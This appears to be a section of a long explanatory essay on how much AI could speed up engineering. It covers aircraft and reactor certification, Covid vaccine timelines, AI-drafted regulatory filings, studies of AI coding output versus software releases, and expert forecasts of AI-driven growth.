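Boeing's smallest 737 MAX, the MAX 7, took a long time to certify even though it needed little flying. The FAA (2026) approved it in August 2026 after what the agency called almost a decade of review. Its test flights totaled only 686 hours, or about 29 days of continuous flying. The longer MAX 10 had finished its certification flights by July, according to Boeing (2026), but regulators were still reviewing the documents in September.

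### Nuclear reactors

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. A company usually spends years discussing its design with NRC staff before it applies. The staff check that the application is complete, then review the plant's safety and environmental effects and send the company rounds of questions. An independent committee of experts advises the commission, which decides after a hearing. The company can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a single licence that covers both.

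Nuclear licence reviews take years, but building a large plant takes longer. Southern Company applied for a combined licence for two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. An instant review would have shortened the project from 15 years to about 11, making it 1.3 times faster.

The NRC has reviewed second versions much faster than first ones.

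| Design | Review of the first version | Review of the next version |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale small reactor | 41 months | 22 months |
| Kairos Hermes test reactor | About 26 months | 16 months |

The reviewers could reuse much of their earlier analysis because the second versions closely resembled the first, which favours incremental innovation. A reactor design far beyond anything the reviewers had seen would lose this advantage, and engineers would also have to test any new materials, which can take years of irradiation.

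NuScale also did years of work before its official review began. It started talking to the NRC in 2008 and applied at the end of 2016. The application was about 12,000 pages long and, according to NuScale, took more than two million hours of work. AI could make the writing much faster, but much of that effort went into calculations and experiments, including tests on a scaled-down model of the reactor. NuScale got its approval, but its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because of rising costs.

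In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within 12. The order also required the commission to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. A companion order opened a separate route through the Energy Department for test reactors, which could help companies collect evidence earlier.

The first large review to finish after the order was the NRC staff's safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. They completed it in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission issued a construction permit in March 2026. The order may not explain all of the time saved, because the agency was already required by a 2024 law to work faster and the staff were ahead of schedule before the order. TerraPower still has to build the plant and get an operating licence, and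 it doesn't expect to finish before about 2030. Saving nine months is useful, but it is a small part of the project's total time.

### What Covid vaccines sped up

Covid vaccines are the best evidence that regulated development can go about ten times faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later and gave it to the first volunteer in March. Pfizer and BioNTech began a trial with about 44,000 participants in July, and US regulators authorized their vaccine on 11 December, 335 days after the sequence was published. Vaccines often take ten years or more, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four years.

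The design took less than 1% of that time, so designing faster would have saved almost none of it. Most of the speedup came from doing steps in parallel. Companies planned the large trials while the small ones were still running. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that they might have to throw some doses away. Regulators answered questions within days, and some, including Britain's, reviewed results as they came in. The FDA took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application.

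Regulators still required large trials of the COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA also asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, a wait that doing other work in parallel could not shorten. But it first granted only an emergency authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. Pfizer's vaccine got full approval in August 2021.

The pandemic sped up the vaccine trials. Pfizer's result depended on 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group, and the virus was spreading so quickly that these accumulated in less than four months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many people.

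The vaccines also relied on decades of earlier research. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that the immune system reacts to it less strongly. A drug approved in 2018 had already shown that tiny fat particles could carry RNA into human cells. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had found two small changes that hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. HIV researchers have had no such head start, and after working on a vaccine since the 1980s, they still don't know which design would protect people.

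### Delays that protect the public and delays that don't

Approving products faster can be dangerous. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries where it was sold. Regulators certified the 737 MAX only 13 months after its first flight. A flaw in its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

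Delays also cause deaths when the product is good. If a new drug would save 1,200 people a year, each extra month of review leads to 100 deaths. The extra month is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that on average, for instance if it has a 2% chance of stopping a drug that would kill 10,000. Economists led by Andrew Lo similarly compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. They found that the usual standard of proof is too strict for the deadliest diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, and slightly too lax for some milder ones.

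A single delay can include both useful and useless time. Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA required Boeing to redesign the system that keeps ice off the engine inlets, because it could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. The redesign made the aircraft safer, but hundreds of other 737 MAX aircraft with the same system were already carrying passengers, with instructions to pilots on how to avoid the problem. Holding back the new model did not protect those passengers in the meantime, but it put pressure on Boeing to finish a fix that the older aircraft will also get.

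In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, the NRC's 18-month limit could also lead to rushed reviews, particularly if the NRC loses experienced reviewers.

Shortening the waiting would be safer than lowering the standard of evidence. Regulators can review results as they arrive, accept each other's inspections and tell companies early which tests they will want. They can also allow a limited launch and collect data before wider use. A limited launch works better for drugs, where doctors can monitor the first patients closely, than for reactors, where a single failure could affect a whole region.

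### Applications that AI writes and reviews

Companies already use AI to draft documents for regulators. The drug maker Novo Nordisk has reported that Anthropic's Claude can draft a clinical study report in about ten minutes, which used to take more than ten weeks. People still check the drafts, and the figure comes from a success story published by the software's supplier. Even if every report took ten weeks less, an average drug with one main report for each of its three trial phases would reach the market only about seven months sooner, in a process that takes more than ten years. Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced in 2025 that they would use AI to help assemble the safety reports required for nuclear reactor licences.

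Regulators use AI too. In June 2025, the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that summarizes reports of side effects and compares drug labels. An agency scientist said that an earlier pilot had cut some tasks from three days to minutes. But in July, staff told CNN that Elsa sometimes made up studies. A reviewer who has to check every citation may save little time, though newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

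AI could produce documents faster than people can review them. This has already happened with research grants. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six applications a year after AI tools had helped some submit far more, including one who submitted over 40 in a single round.

If an agency can review 60 applications a year and receives 100, the backlog grows by 40 a year, and after three years a new applicant waits two years for review to begin. Drug regulators are protected from the worst backlogs because companies must pay for expensive phase III trials before applying for approval, which limits the number of applications. Reviewers would face more pressure before human trials begin. In the United States, a company can start its first human trial 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency objects. If AI multiplied these plans tenfold, reviewers would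 have to check each one less carefully or block more of them.

Agencies can hire more people, and companies already pay much of the cost of review. The fee for a drug application is more than $4 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants by the hour. But a new reviewer needs years of experience to judge an unfamiliar aircraft or reactor, and AI companies compete for many of the same engineers.

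AI reviewers could expand capacity much faster, but they may miss the same errors as the AI systems that write the applications. One supplier incorrectly reused 787 data for the 777X. A language model could easily repeat that kind of mistake across thousands of pages, and a similar model might accept it because the text is consistent. Agencies could reduce that risk by using different models, giving them the raw test data instead of the company's summary, and having people recheck a random sample of results.

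## Software as a case with little physical testing

A company can test a new program within minutes, copy it at almost no cost and release it the same day, usually without asking a regulator. Yet two large studies from 2026 suggest that AI that writes code several times faster doesn't yet deliver finished software several times faster. Developers using AI produced far more code, but the gain shrank at almost every step between writing the code and getting people to use it. Factories, physical tests and approval are therefore probably not all that holds engineering back.

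### A firm that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

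The researchers estimated how much of this increase AI caused by comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI coding tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level with heavier use. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, for instance through company-wide review software, so its full effect is between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

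The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, which argues against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals mostly reflect mistakes that people notice quickly.

Code review limited the gain, even though this company had many new projects and put no cap on AI spending. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company kept up mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%.

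AI-written pull requests also took 22% longer to get from the first commit to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers. A team in this position can make twice as many separate improvements, but a feature that needs ten changes made one after another may arrive no sooner.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference. Incremental innovation in engineering usually means changing a complicated existing product, so the 12% figure may be the better guide to gains there.

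### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

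People often adopt a new tool just as they are getting busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never visibly adopted the tool, and took the match's output from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by 2025. For each pair they calculated

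effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

The researchers prefer the results from 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and developers who adopted Docker, a program for packaging software, saved about 23% more changes. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of AI agents, but not most of it.

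| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% |

The effects of all three kinds of tool add up to about 180% more commits. The economists could not measure how autonomous agents affected releases, so a fairer comparison uses only the two kinds of tool in the table, which together give 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

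The 180% figure also gives occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts the same as someone who goes from 50 to 150. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to only about 90%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model much like Jones's. At each stage, people have to add work of their own, such as reviewing changes and fitting them together. If one stage produces g times as much and people's work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

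[0.75 · g^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 plays the same role as θ in Jones's model, so these bottlenecks are stronger than at his usual value of −1. Even with unlimited code, the formula gives at most 59% more files and, four stages later, at most 9% more releases, which is about the increase autocomplete has already delivered. Interactive agents produced a larger increase, presumably because they also help with later stages, such as by summarizing changes for reviewers. The economists fitted the formula to only five figures for autocomplete, so its exact numbers are not very reliable.

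Counting releases may also understate the gain. A team that puts twice as many improvements into each release, but releases as often as before, shows no gain. Counting product generations has the same problem, because each generation can bring a larger improvement even if the number of generations stays fixed. The estimate also leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted AI, so it misses anyone AI helped to publish a first program.

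### Apps without users

If each release had become much more valuable, some of the extra releases should have attracted users. Demirer and colleagues looked for this in app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and Google's Android store recovered modestly after years of decline.

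Total use of the new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or, for Apple, ratings, did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

One explanation is that AI has made it easy to write an app but not to work out what people want. Another is that people have limited time to look for new apps, so even good ones go unnoticed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only new apps, so they would miss most incremental innovation, which improves apps that people already use.

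### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic has reported a far larger increase. According to Infobae, the company said in its October 2026 securities filing that the code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level. Its model Claude writes about 90% of that code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

The increase in code volume had been eightfold one quarter earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff said AI had raised their output about fourfold. If the two code figures count the same thing, volume grew almost sixfold in three months, and useful work probably grew more slowly.

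The number of lines of code is a poor measure of progress. AI agents often write longer code than a person would for the same job, and they also produce tests and temporary scripts. Code that replaces older code adds to the count even if the program does nothing new, and every extra line may need maintenance later. In the GitHub study, developers with interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines but made only 1.2 times as many releases.

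### Whether companies have yet to adapt

These gains may be small because, as Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they reflect workflows designed before AI. He suggests making teams smaller and moving more people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Factories needed decades to reorganize around electric motors, and most of these developers had used AI agents for less than a year.

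The two studies differ on what makes the gain grow. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with the amount they had used AI, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of those releases, so that comparison is weak. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain shrank and then levelled off under two versions of the underlying model, but rose sharply after a third, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. If better models drive the growth, much of it could arrive before companies reorganize. Models have improved a great deal since then, as METR's time horizons show, so both studies probably understate what current tools can do.

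Later data could show whether adaptation is the main problem. If it is, releases should catch up with commits at companies that adopted AI early, and the time from first code to release should fall. Companies founded after coding agents appeared should release more useful software per person than older ones. If the limit is instead human judgement or users' attention, commits will keep rising while releases and use hardly change. A company could test this directly by letting AI approve and release changes for some randomly chosen teams, then counting how many of the new features customers still use a year later.

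### More papers without faster progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about science. They note that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

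They think extra output can even slow progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when more appear, they pay more attention to work that is already famous, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI could strengthen both effects and also spread mistakes. The two researchers report that errors in machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI.

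The best reply is that steady progress doesn't prove the extra research was useless. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, progress would have slowed much more without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the pattern, because new fields keep opening up and bringing their own easy discoveries. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the essay describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while people who predict a century of progress in a decade mean something far more capable. An AI system that could read every paper and check every calculation would remove much of the shortage of researchers' attention.

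The argument also applies less to engineering than to science. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that companies fix faulty software because customers notice the faults, while errors in papers can survive for years. An airline will likewise notice if a new engine burns more fuel than its maker promised. Their warning applies better to the early stages of engineering, where AI can propose designs or crystals faster than anyone can check them.

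### What software can tell us about hardware

Over the next few years, AI will probably speed up physical engineering less than it speeds up software. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI. Models have learned from huge amounts of public code, and a computer can check much of their work automatically. A company can also let AI reviewers approve software changes because it can repair a bad release the next day, whereas it can't repair a turbine disc that quickly once the disc is in service.

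Suppose AI raised a design office's total output by 30%, matching the increase in releases. In the ten-year programme with three years of design, the design stage would shrink to about 2.3 years, and the whole programme would run only 1.07 times as fast. Speeding up individual design tasks tenfold would not change this if people still took as long to review and combine the designs.

But the results from software may understate the later gains in hardware. Most of the evidence comes from tools that are a year or more old. Many engineering customers also know exactly what they want, such as lower fuel burn or a longer-lasting battery, and a company that offers it doesn't have to compete for attention with 100,000 new apps a month. Some reviews will also be easier to automate, because a well-validated simulation can check a part's strength or weight against a requirement, while app reviewers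 often have to judge whether a feature is worth having.

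## Forecasts and expert surveys

Researchers have asked economists, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) how much AI will speed up progress. The typical respondent expects very capable AI to roughly double economic growth, far less than a century of progress in a decade. But hardly any of the questions concern engineering directly, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast such changes decades ahead.

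### Six years of AI progress in two

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon take only two. According to the report, their estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

METR (2025) ran that study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with older algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

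| Group | Median, no condition | Median if AI beats researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AI forecasting specialists | 20% | 20.5% |
| 10 superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The 18% figure comes from the superforecasters, and the specialists' estimate hardly changed. The group is so small that one person changing their mind can noticeably shift a median, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

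The 18% is also easy to misread as a forecast of what will happen. If c is the chance that AI does outperform researchers on such projects, then

overall chance = c · (chance if it does) + (1 − c) · (chance if it doesn't)

A forecaster who answered 8% and 18% could put c at no more than 8/18, or 44%, so the 18% would describe a future that this forecaster thought less likely than not. Group medians don't have to obey the formula exactly, but the same caution applies to them.

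A threefold speed-up of this kind, which would fit six years of progress into two, is more demanding than it sounds. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 15 a year, or about 11 million over six years. Achieving the same increase in two years would take growth of almost 3,400-fold a year. Participants thought a big acceleration in computing power was unlikely. If it kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to become about 675 times as efficient each year.

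All of this concerns AI, so a "yes" would not mean that aircraft or engines had improved faster. METR also asked about four extreme events in the wider world, including global energy use doubling within a year. The specialists' median forecast was over 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when asked to assume that AI progress had accelerated threefold or even tenfold. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AI as capable as people in all areas, while superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers. On energy, construction times support the superforecasters' view. Doubling the world's energy use in a year would require building about as much supply as people have built in all of history, and the first new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant took 11 years from licence to operation.

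Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the OECD. AI progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did after 2000. They consider all four scenarios plausible. Even in the fastest scenario, AI largely trails people at physical tasks unless it was built for a particular one, so design would speed up before testing and manufacturing.

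### Economic growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treated how capable AI will become and what it will do to the economy as separate questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, which has the same title, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 ordinary Americans. The participants answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

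Respondents forecast US growth unconditionally and under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches their cost and reliability, and can shorten years of research to months or even days. The organizers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration difficulties could still delay AI's use.

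The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in the tenth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the answers for advanced economies, which have grown about 2% a year over the past two decades. The last column of the table converts each growth rate into years of growth at that 2% rate.

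| Median forecast | Growth per year | Years of 2% growth in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, no condition (Karger and colleagues) | 2.5% | 12 |
| Economists, rapid AI (Karger and colleagues) | 3.5% | 17 |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI, in 2050 | 5% | 25 |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI, one-in-ten chance | 10% or more | 48 or more |
| Needed for a century in a decade | 22% | 100 |

Even assuming that AI could do years of research in months, the economists forecast growth no faster than the United States has had before. The median LEAP expert sees a one-in-ten chance of growth fast enough to fit about half a century's worth of growth into a decade.

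These forecasts don't rule out much faster progress in particular kinds of engineering. Computing has long improved far faster than the economy as a whole, so someone could expect both 5% economic growth and a tenfold speed-up in chip design without contradiction. A tenfold speed-up across most of engineering would be hard to reconcile with 3.5% growth, unless hardly anyone bought the resulting products.

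### Medicine and electricity

In the same wave, the median expert expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and to 85 if it is slow. The gain of 16 years under rapid progress is 2.7 times the gain of 6 years under slow progress, but only 1.2 times the gain of about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, an equally long period. The ratios differ because the experts expect progress without powerful AI to be slower than it used to be. Adding years may well have become harder, since some of the earlier gains came from preventing deaths among children.

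Experts also expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. Many doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing treatments. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty.

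An earlier wave, summarized in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), collected forecasts about drug discovery from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 5% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of experts predicted more than 50% for 2040 and another quarter predicted less than 10%. However, a high share wouldn't show that medicine was advancing faster, because the share could reach 100% if every company used AI, even if the number and quality of new drugs stayed the same.

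The same experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. That growth looks too slow to power the yearly doubling of AI hardware in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, unless chips become far more efficient.

### Specialists, economists and superforecasters

People's professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts overall. Drug discovery was an exception. The superforecasters' median for 2040 was 45%, while the experts' was 25% and the public expected 15%.

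Most of the panel also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. Those executives know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, but they benefit when investors believe them.

People within each profession disagreed a great deal. On questions that let them express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. The median forecast of 25% for AI drugs is therefore a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

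Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. The specialists and superforecasters in METR's pilot divided in much the same way. Evidence about how fast capable AI changes factories, hospitals and test programmes would therefore settle more of the disagreement than further evidence that AI is improving quickly.

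### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters were too cautious about mathematics. In the same 2025 wave, LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low estimates thought these problems needed deep new concepts that current kinds of AI could not produce.

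Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an internal AI system's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a computer-checkable proof. The solution shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

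The forecasts were not quite as far off as this suggests. Under LEAP's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and people who gave it a low probability will score well even though two proofs already exist.

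Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to simulate the air around a wing, but the proof doesn't make those simulations any faster or more accurate. The proof is strong evidence that forecasters can underestimate AI on problems whose solutions a computer can check, but weak evidence about whether they underestimate it on engineering problems such as designing turbine blades.

For hands-on work, by contrast, forecasters have overestimated how much AI helps. In a randomized trial, novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.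 Virologists had expected 30% and 40%, so knowing the subject did not help them. The trial tested only novices, and skilled technicians might get more out of AI.

LEAP also asked experts to forecast the spread of a physical technology, driverless cars. These provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulator after another. He thinks AI's abilities build up faster than people put them to use.

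The broadest check of forecasting accuracy so far comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those forecasts looked at most three years ahead. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says later results will have to show how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years.

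### Hanson's guess about nanotechnology

Drexler's prediction of machines that build products from molecules is an older long-range forecast. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson accepted that physics allows such machines but objected that this says very little about when anyone will build them, since technology could reach that point after a few more centuries of steady growth, or after millennia if growth slowed. He thought Drexler's only argument for a sudden arrival was that the finished machines would work fast. Hanson pointed out that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but that this didn't let the first industrial nation conquer it.

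Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, without noticeable acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, so the low end is somewhat earlier than he gave. There is no agreed way to measure the fraction, and he asked other experts for their estimates.

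One reader replied that the estimate of 63 to 243 years was reasonable if humans did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed up the work. A tenfold speedup would reduce the estimate to between 6 and 24 years. Protein design gives that reply some support, because AI removed a long-standing obstacle there, and someone extrapolating from the slow decades before AI would have missed the change.

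That doesn't mean the rest will be quick, and Drexler gives no date. He writes in AI Prospects that advanced nanotechnology now matters less to the future than it might seem, because more ordinary advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research lead in the same direction.

### Why the answers differ

Small differences in wording can change what a number means. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the panel had forecast what share of its members would choose that description in 2030. A panelist could answer 23% while being certain that most members would choose "moderate". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers pointed this out. Karger and colleagues asked respondents for their own probabilities, and the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined.

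Forecasts can also depend on the starting figure experts are given. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030, a ninefold rise. A revised estimate later put the starting figure at about 4.1%, which makes the same forecast a little over a fourfold rise. Some experts would probably have answered differently if they had seen the newer figure.

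All of these surveys also closed before the Navier–Stokes proof, and opinions may have changed since. LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat an earlier question, one about AI's impact on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Repeated questions show how quickly the same people change their minds.

The forecasts for the next few years deserve some weight, especially where the outcome is easy to measure. The forecasts for 2050 and beyond add little independent evidence because they mostly reflect how informed people weigh the same arguments about bottlenecks. They shouldn't outweigh direct measurements of how long a fatigue test or a drug trial takes.

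A better survey would include questions about the products themselves, such as how much less fuel the best new airliner in 2040 will burn than today's best. At the historical rate of 1.3% a year, the answer would be about 17%. A compression factor of 10 over the same 14 years would raise it to 84%, if a cut that large is physically possible.
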